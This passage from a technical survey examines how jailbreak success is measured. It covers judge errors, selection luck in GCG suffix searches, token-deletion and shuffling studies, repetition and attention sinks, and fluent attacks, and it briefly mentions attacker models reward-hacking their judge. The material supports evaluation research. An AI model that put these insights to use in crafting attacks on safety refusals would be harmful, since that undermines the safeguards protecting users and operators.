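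Later work has found equally large disagreements between judges. The table below pools Nguyen and colleagues' results for their three models, for a total of 150 combinations of request and model. The classifier is a small model trained on human preferences between responses, and the graded judge is Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. DeepInception is a hand-written template that wraps the request in layers of fiction.

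| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the translated responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only put the request back into English, with neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. Compared with the graded judge, the classifier scores one of translation and DeepInception far higher and the other far lower, so it isn't just a stricter or more lenient version of that judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check their graded judge against human labels, so its figures can't be assumed to be the true rates either.

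Chouldechova and colleagues write the problem as an equation. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If a suffix never works, α is zero and the reported rate equals the FPR. Subtracting the no-suffix baseline removes this error only if the judge is wrong equally often with and without the suffix.

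Some of the apparent effect of adversarial prompts may come from errors by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may produce more confused responses, which judges often misread as compliance. Vega and colleagues had people check 1,220 of their results and found that the judge reported a false success for 2.4% of unchanged requests and 12.5% of those with random suffixes. The judge had more chances to be wrong about requests with suffixes, because each suffix could produce a different response. But the number of tries can't explain everything, because with the same number, the rate was 5.5% when the random string came before the request and 19.7% when the edits replaced characters within it.

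Judge errors can also depend on the target model. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge both often marked a certain type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Comparing models using these judgments would make Claude 2.1 look more vulnerable than it is.

### Picking a lucky string

Even with a perfect judge and a correct baseline, a search over many prompts can produce a winner by luck. Suppose researchers try 1,000 suffixes on 10 requests each. None of the suffixes has any effect, and the model complies 5% of the time regardless, which is close to the average baseline that Golchin and Wetter measured. The number of successes for one suffix, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

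P(X = k) = C(10, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(10−k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 requests succeed. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes are 59.874%, 31.512%, 7.463% and 1.048%. That leaves 0.103% for four or more, so each suffix has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 40% or better. With a thousand suffixes, the probability that none scores that high is (1 − 0.00103)^1000, or about 36%, so the probability that at least one does is about 64%.

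The researchers could then truthfully report that their best suffix raised the success rate from 5% to 40%. An ordinary significance test on that suffix alone would make the result look very unlikely to be chance, because the test would not account for the other 999 suffixes.

Researchers can expose the error by testing the suffix on new requests. Because its original score came from luck, it should succeed on about five of 100 new requests, and the chance of more than 10 successes is around 1%. A suffix that really worked 40% of the time would succeed on about 40. The researchers should choose the suffix before they see the new results, because testing their best 50 suffixes on the new requests and reporting the winner would be another search.

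The calculation assumes that every try is independent and equally likely to succeed, but real requests differ in difficulty. If the model always complies with one particular request and never with the others, all 1,000 suffixes will score 1 out of 10 and none will stand out. The no-suffix control would also score 1 out of 10, which would show that the suffixes had no effect.

Luck of this kind may also help explain why the most successful suffix in *Don't Say No* did not have the lowest loss. If many suffixes in the GCG run were about equally good, which one scored highest would depend on chance. Retesting the most successful suffix and the lowest-loss suffix on new requests would help show whether the difference between them was real.

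Selection also multiplies judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it would credit an attack that gets 50 tries per request with success on 39.5% of requests, even if every response was worthless. Testing on new requests doesn't correct this, because the judge will make the same mistakes if the attack again gets 50 tries. Only a second judge, or people reading the responses the first judge accepted, can find the error.

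New requests also have to be different from the old ones. Golchin and Wetter compared the 520 requests in AdvBench and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another request in the set, using a similarity threshold of 0.95. If researchers divide such a set at random, many of the "unseen" requests will be close copies of ones the search has already used. A suffix that happened to make the model comply with one request may well work on its copy, so researchers need to group the near-duplicates first and keep each group on one side of the split.

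## Which tokens matter when they are removed or replaced

Once a prompt has passed the checks for baselines, judge errors and luck, experimenters can look for the tokens responsible by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. They can delete a token, replace it with another, or reorder the tokens. With random sampling switched off, any change in the response must come from the edit.

Deleting a token shows whether the model's response depends on it when all the others are present. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier and creates a new pair of neighbours, and either change could alter the response. Replacing the token keeps the length the same and tests whether that particular token matters in that position. But the substitute adds its own content, so experimenters have to try many substitutes before they conclude that the original token mattered. Reordering keeps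 the same tokens and tests whether their order matters.

Deleting "The" from the harmless prompt "The capital of France is" will probably not stop a model from continuing with "Paris". Replacing "France" with "Japan" will probably change the continuation to "Tokyo". Scrambling the words leaves the topic clear, but a city may no longer be the most likely continuation.

The results also depend on what counts as the same response. A token whose removal changes only a comma is necessary if the wording has to stay identical, but it may be unnecessary if the model only has to avoid refusing.

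### Deleting tokens from harmless prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the most detailed deletion experiment, on prompts that elicit ordinary text. They let Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia and dropped any continuation that resembled the real one, since the model might have memorized it. They then used a variant of GCG to search for ten tokens that made the model produce exactly the same continuation, which gave them 208 machine-made prompts with continuations of about eight tokens. Pythia-6.9B has no refusal training, so these prompts did not have to overcome refusals.

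The shortening procedure deleted each of a prompt's ten tokens in turn and checked whether the model still produced the identical continuation. If several of the nine-token versions passed, it kept one at random. It then repeated these steps on the shorter prompt until every deletion changed the continuation.

Tokens could be removed from 73.2% of the prompts, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. Across all prompts, the average loss was about 1.9 tokens, or roughly a fifth of all tokens.

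In one example, the model continued the prompt with a line from a film review that called the film a mess worth seeing. The deletions removed the word "proper", the letters "SP" and the number 184, but left "critics" and the opening quotation mark at the end of the prompt. The remaining tokens make some sense, because a quoted review could naturally begin at a quotation mark soon after "critics".

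Rakotonirina and colleagues also sorted the tokens into language-like and non-linguistic ones, such as digits, punctuation and fragments of code. Non-linguistic tokens made up 28.4% of all tokens, 46.6% of the pruned tokens and 24.1% of those that stayed. These figures imply that about 31% of non-linguistic tokens were prunable, compared with 14% of language-like ones. Non-linguistic tokens were therefore about twice as likely to be prunable, but more than two-thirds of them were still needed to produce the exact continuation.

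The last token was almost never prunable. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the machine-made prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but pairs formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation are about as common there as neighbouring pairs in natural text. This may not apply to the last token of a jailbreak suffix, because chat models usually receive formatting text between the user's message and the response.

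The researchers repeated the deletions on five other models and on the original Wikipedia passages. The passages averaged about 39 tokens, so the last column covers only their last ten.

| Model | Machine-made prompts with a prunable token | Natural prompts with a prunable token among the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 95% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.2% | 95% |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 99% |
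| OLMo-1B | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 90% |

OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only model in the table trained to follow instructions, which makes it the closest to the usual targets of jailbreaks. Its machine-made prompts lost only 0.4 tokens on average. Its natural prompts were still easy to shorten, so the model isn't sensitive to every deletion. A sample of 104 prompts from one such model is too small to show that instruction training makes machine-made prompts harder to shorten. But the result does show that the 73.2% for Pythia-6.9B doesn't hold for every model.

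Many tokens in natural text are also prunable, even though no search algorithm added them to fill a fixed length. On Pythia-6.9B, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the natural prompts without changing the continuation. People write more than a model needs to produce the same next few words, so a prunable token is not necessarily an artifact of generation.

### Fillers and key tokens

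For the replacement test, Rakotonirina and colleagues started from the shortened prompts and tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens of the training data in each slot. They counted how many left the continuation unchanged. At least one substitute worked for 76.4% of the tokens. The average was 302.8 substitutes per token and the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had very many substitutes.

Fillers are tokens with many substitutes, and key tokens are those with few. The difference is one of degree, though the paper's illustrations use 50 substitutes as the cutoff. Non-linguistic tokens had a median of 73.5 substitutes, compared with 9 for language-like tokens.

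One prompt includes the words "Several" and "feather", and the model continues it with "as if they were a single bird". Replacing "Several" with the unrelated "Accordingly" does not change the continuation, as one would expect of a filler. Replacing "feather" with "bands" changes it to "as if they were a single band". "Bird" evidently came from "feather", although no grammatical sentence connects the two words.

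The substitutes for key tokens tend to be close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran". The researchers also examined replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. If the model were combining the meanings of the tokens, the new token should be closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. This was true in 59% of cases, a modest tendency, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%.

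Fillers may also carry some meaning. Digits and common surnames are among the most frequent tokens in large sets of substitutes. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the model may need a number or a name in that slot, but not a particular one. If so, a filler such as "Smith" still indicates that a person is involved.

The four researchers also labelled tokens as important or unimportant by intuition. The tokens they labelled important had a median of two substitutes, far fewer than the rest. They could see the continuation while labelling, so the result shows that people can partly make sense of such prompts afterwards, but not that anyone could predict what an unreadable prompt will do.

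Key tokens fit the loose definition of a feature well, since they change the output consistently and in a way related to their meaning. But the task almost guarantees that some such tokens will exist, because for the model to write about a bird, something in the prompt has to point to birds. A jailbreak suffix follows a request that already supplies the topic and only has to prevent a refusal, so its necessary tokens may work quite differently.

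### Shortening jailbreak suffixes

*Mask-GCG* tested jailbreak suffixes directly, using 50 requests from AdvBench and three chat models from 2023: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The method gives each position in the suffix a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's internal representation, so a mask near 0 almost removes the token's effect. During the search, a penalty pushes all the masks down, while the attack loss pushes up the masks of tokens that the attack depends on. From time to time, the method deletes the token with the lowest mask if that mask is below a threshold. If the loss then rises, the method puts the token back.

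The researchers report that over 83% of tokens were "high-impact" in most cases, meaning that their masks ended above the threshold. Many of the remaining 17% also stayed, and thirty-token GCG suffixes shrank by only 7.5% on average, or two to three tokens. The researchers explain that a low mask makes a token a candidate for deletion, but the method removes only candidates with negligible influence.

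The reduction also varied widely around 7.5%. It averaged 10.5% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 2.1% on Vicuna-7B, and one suffix shrank by 40%, from 30 tokens to 18. Twenty-token suffixes shrank by 4.1%, or less than one token on average. With a GCG variant that succeeds quickly, thirty-token suffixes shrank by only 2.4%, and the researchers suggest that the search ended before there was time to prune. The amount of pruning therefore depends partly on how long the method ran, and it may have left other removable tokens in place.

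Shortening the suffixes had little effect on their overall success. Across the three models, thirty-token GCG suffixes succeeded on 122 of 150 attempts, and the shortened *Mask-GCG* versions succeeded on 117. With twenty-token suffixes, both succeeded on 115, although the counts for individual models changed in different directions. Success was judged by keyword matching, so these figures are better evidence of whether the models refused than of what they answered.

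However, GCG keeps swapping the remaining tokens while the method prunes, so the final suffix can consist of entirely different tokens from the one that ordinary GCG would have found. The results show that the search can succeed with slightly fewer tokens, but not that two or three tokens in a finished GCG suffix had no effect. To test that, researchers would have to delete tokens from finished suffixes without any further search and judge the complete responses.

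For the same reason, the 7.5% isn't directly comparable with the roughly 20% of tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete on Pythia-6.9B. Their rule was stricter in one way, since the continuation had to stay identical, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers. A stricter rule would normally leave fewer removable tokens, yet they could remove a larger share. *Mask-GCG*'s cautious pruning could explain this, as could the difference between base and chat models.

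### Influential tokens and rare tokens

Both experiments either remove a token or keep it. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured how much each token matters. They compared a prompt p with the same prompt without its token i, written p₋ᵢ. First they sampled continuations d₁ to dₙ from the model given the full prompt. The influence of the token is

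sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ [log P(dⱼ | p) − log P(dⱼ | p₋ᵢ)]

This score estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score near zero means the continuations are about as likely without the token as with it. The score also detects deletions that make a continuation less likely without changing it, which a test for identical continuations would miss.

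Melamed and colleagues applied it to 17 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens to make its prompts easier to interpret. Each prompt was automatically optimized to produce continuations similar to those of an ordinary prompt.

One token usually mattered far more than the rest. For a sentence from the story model about a boy called Bob showing a picture, deleting the full stop scored 17.82 and deleting "Bob" scored 1.07. In the machine-made imitation, the final exclamation mark scored 14.04 and the next-highest token, the name "Timothy", scored 2.55. Natural and machine-made prompts generally showed the same pattern, so dependence on one token isn't peculiar to the search.

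In the base models, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark. The position of the mark can explain why prunable tokens are also often punctuation. A mark at the end signals that one sentence has finished and another is about to begin, but a mark in the middle of a jumble may signal nothing. Deleting all the punctuation from an unreadable prompt on the assumption that it is noise could therefore remove the most important token.

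For two of the models, Melamed and colleagues could also look up how common each token was in the training data. Most tokens in the machine-made prompts were rarer than those in natural prompts. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned too little about rare tokens, so these tokens would give a stronger signal during the search.

They don't rule out a simpler explanation. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, and GCG doesn't favor common words, so even an almost random search would produce mostly rare tokens. Their figures fit this explanation. On a measure of how evenly the prompts drew on their tokens, where 1 means that every token appears equally often, the machine-made prompts scored 0.93 on Pythia-1.4B and the natural prompts 0.80. A better test would compare the influence of rare and common tokens within the same prompt. If the rare tokens had no more influence than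 the common ones, their rarity would be an artifact of generation.

### Does the order of tokens matter?

Published results agree that shuffling the tokens of machine-made prompts usually makes them less effective, so token order matters even though it often looks random. The results conflict on whether shuffling harms machine-made prompts more than natural ones.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) found machine-made prompts more fragile than handwritten ones. They used AutoPrompt to find prompts that help RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, shuffling the machine-made prompt reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a handwritten prompt reduced it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers had trained the whole model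 on the task with the handwritten prompt. Accuracy was still 94.6% when they deleted that prompt, so the order of its words could hardly have mattered.

Token order mattered more in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), which used five-token AutoPrompt prompts to retrieve facts such as a person's birthplace. After shuffling, prompts for BERT-base kept 23% of their original accuracy and those for T5-large kept 36%. Prompts optimized on both models together kept 28% and worked better on other models, so the researchers suggested that prompts that depend less on order may generalize better. But results varied by six or seven percentage points across repeated shufflings, so the difference between 23% and 28% is weak evidence for this.

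In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that machine-made imitations of ordinary prompts were sensitive to shuffling on some model families and robust on others. Replacing tokens harmed the imitations more than the originals on every family they tried, which they take as a sign that even the strange tokens play a part. Rakotonirina and colleagues, who tried 10,000 substitutes per slot, point out that the replacement test always used the same placeholder for unknown text. That placeholder may do harm in a slot where many other tokens would work.

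In their own 2024 experiment on Pythia-6.9B, shuffling a prompt's tokens almost completely changed the continuation. They compared the new continuation with the original using BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.03 for shuffled machine-made prompts and 0.02 for shuffled natural ones. Keeping the last token in place raised the score for machine-made prompts only to 0.06, although they had expected the earlier tokens to behave like an unordered set of keywords. One likely reason is that shuffling separates pieces of words and short phrases that belong together. When a pair of neighbouring tokens also occurred in the training data, the order used in the prompt was the more common one in 60.5% of cases.

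Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers measured the damage. A rough hint can be enough for a model to choose among three labels, but not to reproduce a sentence word for word. When both kinds of prompt score close to zero, as they did on Pythia-6.9B, the test can't show which is more fragile. Jailbreak suffixes are also judged by a coarse outcome, refusal or compliance, but none of these experiments shuffled them, so the results don't settle whether token order matters in a GCG suffix.

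### When single deletions give the wrong answer

Deleting one token at a time can also miss tokens that substitute for each other. Suppose a suffix has four tokens, a, b, c and d. It works whenever it contains c together with a or b, and d has no effect. Deleting c breaks the suffix, but deleting only a or only b does nothing because the other is still there. Single deletions therefore make a and b look as useless as d, even though the suffix fails when both are deleted.

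The step-by-step deletion that Rakotonirina and colleagues used avoids part of this error because it tests each shortened version again. It would end with c and either a or b. Which one remains depends on a random choice, but the remaining token looks essential and the other looks like a leftover. Repeating the procedure would reveal this problem, because it would remove d every time, never remove c, and remove a and b about half the time each.

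A fuller answer comes from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce a result together. It considers every order in which someone could add the tokens to an empty suffix and gives each token its average contribution at the moment it joins. For n tokens, where N is the full set and v(S) is 1 if the set S works and 0 if it doesn't, the value of token i is

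φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Since d never changes the result, the six possible orders of a, b and c are enough here.

| Order of adding tokens | Token that makes the suffix work |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

Token c gets credit in four of the six orders, and a and b each get credit in one. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b, 2/3 for c and 0 for d. They add up to 1, the whole effect, and they distinguish the two backups, a and b, from the inert token d.

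Computing exact Shapley values for a twenty-token suffix would require testing over a million subsets, so researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample. The values can also hide how tokens work together. If a suffix depends on two tokens, each gets 1/2 whether the suffix needs both or just one of them. Single deletions distinguish these cases, because removing one token breaks the suffix only if both are needed, so the two methods are best used together.

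Real prompts show signs of such interactions. Ishibashi and colleagues deleted tokens from their ten-token AutoPrompt prompts, both singly and in groups. Deleting each of the last seven tokens separately reduced accuracy by amounts totaling 36.6 percentage points, but deleting all seven together reduced it by only 17.0. This is the opposite of the toy case, where the single losses added up to less than the joint loss. It would be expected if the tokens relied on each other, so that deleting one also reduced what others contributed. Accuracy may also have been approaching the level the model reaches without any useful prompt, which would limit the damage from further deletions.

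If a token is prunable, the model can produce a particular output without it while particular other tokens are present. The token may still matter if one of those others is removed, or its effect may be too small to show in the output. If deleting it lowers the probability of a compliant opening from 99% to 90%, a model that always picks the most likely token will respond the same way, but the same loss could lead to a refusal on a harder request. GCG often optimizes one suffix over many requests, so a token that is useless on one may be the reason the suffix works on another.

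Being prunable also does not prove that a token came from the search, since most of the words in the Wikipedia passages were prunable too. To call a token an artifact of generation with some confidence, researchers would need to find that it makes no difference in several combinations and on many requests, measuring the probability of refusal as well as the final response. They would also need to restart the search, as with leftover placeholders, to check where the token came from. A token that fails these tests does not necessarily exploit a real feature, since it could still be filler or exploit an arbitrary weakness.

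## Whether repeated and disfluent phrases do any work

Some automatically generated prompts repeat one phrase many times. Deleting a single copy won't reliably show whether the repetition matters, because the remaining copies can have the same effect. Researchers have to compare whole versions of the prompt instead.

The repetition may be a by-product of how the attacker model writes. Language models easily fall into loops, and a reward that doesn't penalize length lets the attacker fill the available space. The repetition may also affect the target model, either by giving the phrase a larger share of the model's attention or by disrupting how it processes repeated tokens. Both explanations can apply to the same prompt, since an attacker could fall into a loop by accident and then learn to produce it because the repetition helped.

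### Repetition as a by-product

Language models repeat themselves even when nobody is attacking anything. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) defines a loop as text in which, from some position T onwards, every token equals the token n positions later:

w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T

Researchers gave language models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences, always took the most likely next token, and collected the continuations that ended in a repeating cycle. An attacker model is also a language model, so its prompts can fall into the same kind of repetition.

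Nellessen and Kachman trained an attacker to get a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to misuse tools. Their reward included a gibberish penalty, which applied when, for example, a word occurred five or more times in a row, the text had few distinct three-token sequences, or it compressed unusually well. With the penalty, an attacker limited to one message of up to 1,024 tokens settled on about 70. Without it, the attacker often used all 1,024 tokens, mainly by repeating a demand. In their example, the demand is that the target carry out the action exactly as requested and confirm once.

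The by-product explanation fits this result well. The reward didn't penalize length and scored each attempt with a single number, so training could reinforce every token in a successful prompt, including tokens that had no effect. But training would also have reinforced the repeats if they made the target more likely to comply. Nellessen and Kachman call the repetition "degenerate", but they report only the length of these prompts, not their success rate, and they didn't test the same prompts with the repeats removed.

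The repeats could also have raised the reward without affecting the target. Part of the reward came from a judge model that scored how coherent the attack was, and Nellessen and Kachman say they introduced the penalty partly to prevent strings that confuse this judge. Li and colleagues, who trained attacker models called investigator agents to elicit chosen behaviours, similarly warn that using a language model to verify success could lead to reward hacking, in which the attacker earns a high reward without achieving the intended result.

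The ablation also shows that the number of tokens in these attacks depended on the penalty. Nellessen and Kachman argue that the brevity is not an artifact of the penalty, because the longer prompts contained no additional planning. That is reasonable as a claim about the strategy, but not about the token count. The attack doesn't need repetition, since the single-message attacker used short prompts and reached a peak success rate of 73.1% on the hardest tasks during training.

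A search can produce repetition for the opposite reason, when its objective rewards fluency. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, added a perplexity term to a search descended from GCG and found that it often repeated one token or a short sequence many times. Repetition is a cheap way to lower perplexity, because a model that has seen a word several times in a row expects to see it again. Suppose a text consists of the word "lamp" twenty times, and the model gives the first three copies a probability of 0.001 each and the other 17 a probability of 0.9 each. The perplexity is

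exp[(3 × 6.91 + 17 × 0.105) / 20] ≈ 3.1

which is lower than that of most ordinary prose. One of Thompson and Sklar's attacks scored 17.6 on Llama-2-7B but was nonsense to a human reader. They responded by adding a penalty for repeated tokens and averaging the perplexity over several models, which made it harder for the search to exploit one model's idea of fluent text.

### How repetition could affect the target

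Current language models use attention to pass information between tokens. Each token draws on itself and the tokens before it, and the weight it gives to token j is

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where s_j is a score for how relevant token j is at that point. The weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for attention.

Suppose a four-token phrase follows a 20-token request, and all the attention scores are equal. The phrase gets 4/24 of the attention, or about 17%. Five copies of the phrase get 20/40, or 50%. If 16 tokens of filler replace the four extra copies, the phrase gets only 10%. The request's share falls from 83% to 50% in both longer prompts.

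If a model complies because the request gets less attention, filler should work as well as repetition, but if it complies because the repeated phrase gets more attention, only repetition should work. The example can't show how large either effect would be, because real attention scores are far from equal and a model can learn to give filler very low scores.

Very long repetitions can also disrupt a model's computation. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models that start repeating a single word eventually produce unrelated text, which sometimes appears to come from their training data. The paper traces this to attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. The first token of an input is normally a sink. In Llama-2-7B, the first attention layer marks that token, and a few neurons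 in the next layer then make its internal representation very large, which attracts attention in later layers.

The marking works because the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. Repetition can imitate this situation. Take k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of a token x. In the first layer, the last copy receives

Σ_{j≤k} a_j v_j + (1 − Σ_{j≤k} a_j) v_x

from an attention head, where v_j is the information that token j passes on. All the copies pass on the same v_x, because position affects the attention weights but not this information. As n grows, the total weight on the k earlier tokens shrinks towards zero, and the result approaches v_x, which is what a single x with nothing before it would receive. The layer therefore marks the copies as if each were the first token, and they become sinks too. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version of this result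 for the whole network.

The number of copies matters a great deal. With 20 earlier tokens and equal attention scores, the earlier tokens still have 80% of the attention weight after five copies, but only about 2% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues needed 450 copies to create sinks in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pythia-12B drifted into a passage about 3D printing after only 50 copies of "as", but a phrase that occurs five times in a jailbreak is still repeated far fewer times than was needed to create sinks.

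A repeated demand also contains many different tokens, while the proof covers one repeated token. Yona and colleagues found groups of different tokens that Llama-2's first layer treats alike, and combining tokens from one group can create sinks without exact repetition. A repeated phrase might therefore have a similar effect, but they didn't measure how often combining tokens this way makes a model diverge. Even exact repetition doesn't always create sinks. It failed in Llama-2 for "dust" and some other words.

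There is good evidence that the identified neurons are involved. Switching them off made the representations of the repeated tokens much smaller. A patch that prevents the later tokens from becoming sinks also stopped the divergence in the examples shown, while scores on five ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. But these experiments concern repetition and divergence, not refusal. Researchers could test for a link to refusal by running a repetitive jailbreak on a model with and without the patch. If the patch made no difference to the success rate, these sinks would be an unlikely explanation for why the jailbreak works.

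Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, studied models whose own responses get stuck in a loop. Each layer of a model adds information to a running total called the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues compared these additions at different points in a response to find where looping responses differ from normal ones. They located the signals in layers 0 to 3 for looping responses and in layers 9 to 18 for normal ones. Suppressing part of the residual stream at the chosen layer reduced the rate of looping by 57% on average, and the method also worked on newer models such as Qwen3.6-27B.

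Zhang and colleagues tested whether the early signals help cause the loops, using pairs of inputs to Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed only in an optimized suffix. When they replaced selected first-layer values in the looping runs with those from the normal partner runs, the share of looping responses fell from 100% to 20%. Replacing an equally large random selection reduced it to 60%. When they instead put the selected values from looping runs into normal runs, the normal runs failed to produce proper output but didn't loop. The selected values therefore contribute to looping but are not enough to start it.

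In the study's control condition, harmless requests that involved legitimate repetition had almost the same pattern across layers as ordinary requests, so repeated text doesn't automatically put a model into an abnormal state. However, the study measured runaway repetition rather than refusal, so it can't establish what repeated phrases do in a jailbreak.

### Fluent attacks

Broken grammar and unreadable text could be by-products of the search that generated the prompt, or they could help the prompt work. If attacks still succeed when the search favours fluent text, disfluency isn't necessary for success.

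In their best-known result, Thompson and Sklar searched for a separate prompt for each of the 520 AdvBench requests and succeeded on 96% of them on Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 32.9 for the full user message. They list GCG's success rate as 56%, with a perplexity above 100,000. The difference in success rates doesn't show that fluency makes attacks stronger, because Thompson and Sklar also changed the objective and improved the search.

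However, these runs did not include the repetition penalty, and Thompson and Sklar say the prompts "contain frequent token-repetitions". Some of the low perplexity may therefore come from loops, as in the "lamp" example. The result shows that an attack can succeed without high perplexity, but it is weaker evidence that an attack can succeed with prose people would find fluent.

A second experiment used the repetition penalty and averaged perplexity over several models. The researchers optimized a single prompt on ten requests and three models, then tested it on unseen requests. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 90% of the unseen requests, with a perplexity of 124. The prompt has a long, rambling but partly readable passage before the request and a jumble of formatting instructions after it. It looks much more like language than a typical GCG suffix, though parts of it are clearly not careful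 writing.

Thompson and Sklar then removed parts of this prompt and measured its success on Llama-2-7B again.

| Version of the prompt | Success on unseen requests |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90% |
| Later part of the opening passage removed | 76% |
| All but the first few words of the passage removed | 54% |
| Whole opening passage removed | 43% |
| Formatting instructions after the request removed | 1% |

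Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure what to make of the rambling passage, but this prompt clearly succeeds less often without it. They didn't replace the deleted text with filler, so the passage's wording may matter, or its length may be enough. The jumbled ending is indispensable, but its broken grammar may not be, since the ending contains recognizable instructions about how to respond that might work just as well in complete sentences.

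Some disfluency comes from the search. When Thompson and Sklar started long prompts from random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed in different places. Each patch was fairly fluent, because the perplexity term favours tokens that fit their surroundings, but the whole prompt was incoherent. Starting from empty or meaningful text made the whole prompt more coherent. The mixture of languages therefore comes at least partly from the starting text, like the leftover placeholders in GCG suffixes, though it may still have affected the target.

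Even if a fluent attack works, the disfluent parts of another attack may still have an effect. For example, the plain English instruction "answer in French" can make a model respond in French, and so can a few misspelled French words in no grammatical order. The misspelled words aren't necessary, since the English instruction also works, but they are the only thing in the second prompt that could have caused the response to be in French.

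Disfluency can also have an effect of its own. In Vega and colleagues' experiments, typos created by random deletions in the request made several models more likely to answer. The result doesn't transfer directly to a disfluent suffix, but it shows that models don't always ignore disfluency.

Thompson and Sklar report that a stronger fluency penalty makes attacks weaker. The penalty could have this effect because any added constraint leaves the search with fewer prompts to choose from, so the result doesn't show that disfluency itself helps. Requiring every word to begin with a vowel would probably weaken attacks too, even if words that begin with consonants don't exploit any weakness in the model.

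A more direct approach is to repair the language of a disfluent prompt and see whether it still works. ASETF comes close to this by translating GCG suffixes into fluent text. In Thompson and Sklar's comparison, it has a success rate of 37% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 56% for GCG, so part of the effect could depend on the unreadable form. But translation also replaces the tokens, and Thompson and Sklar note that earlier papers judged success in different ways, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to fluency alone. A cleaner test would compare several repaired versions of a prompt with versions that are edited just as heavily but remain disfluent.

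### A test with four versions

A similar comparison can show whether a repeated phrase matters. Suppose an attacker model writes a prompt that contains one phrase five times. Researchers try four otherwise identical versions on 100 requests each: one with all five copies, one with a single copy, one with a single copy plus enough neutral filler to restore the original length, and one with no copies and enough filler to restore that length. The invented results below show four possible outcomes.

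| Five copies | One copy | One copy plus filler | Filler only | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 57 | 59 | The phrase is inert |
| 60 | 58 | 57 | 30 | The phrase matters, but one copy is enough |
| 60 | 31 | 30 | 28 | Repetition has an effect |
| 60 | 31 | 59 | 57 | Length has an effect |

In the third row, one copy of the phrase does no better than filler, while five copies double the success rate. In the fourth row, filler makes up for the missing copies and works even when the phrase is removed entirely.

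The standard error indicates how much a success rate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the test. For a success rate p on n requests, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 4.9 percentage points for each of the rates between 57% and 60%, 4.6 for 30% and 31%, and 4.5 for 28%. If the versions use separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The difference between 60% and 31% is 29 points, more than four times its standard error of 6.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

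Showing that a phrase has no effect would take more data. The difference between 60 and 58 has a standard error of 7.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 16 points, so five copies could still be considerably better than one. Narrowing the interval to three points on either side would take about 2,050 requests per version.

Researchers can save effort by using the same requests for every version and comparing the results request by request. Suppose five requests succeed only with five copies, three succeed only with one copy, and the other 92 have the same result either way. The difference is still two points, but its standard error falls to 2.8 points.

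Another possible explanation for the first row is that any added text, whether one copy of the phrase, five copies or filler, raises the success rate from 30% to about 60%. A fifth version with neither the phrase nor the filler would settle this. If it also scored close to 60%, the phrase would probably have no effect, but if it scored 30%, almost any addition would raise the rate.

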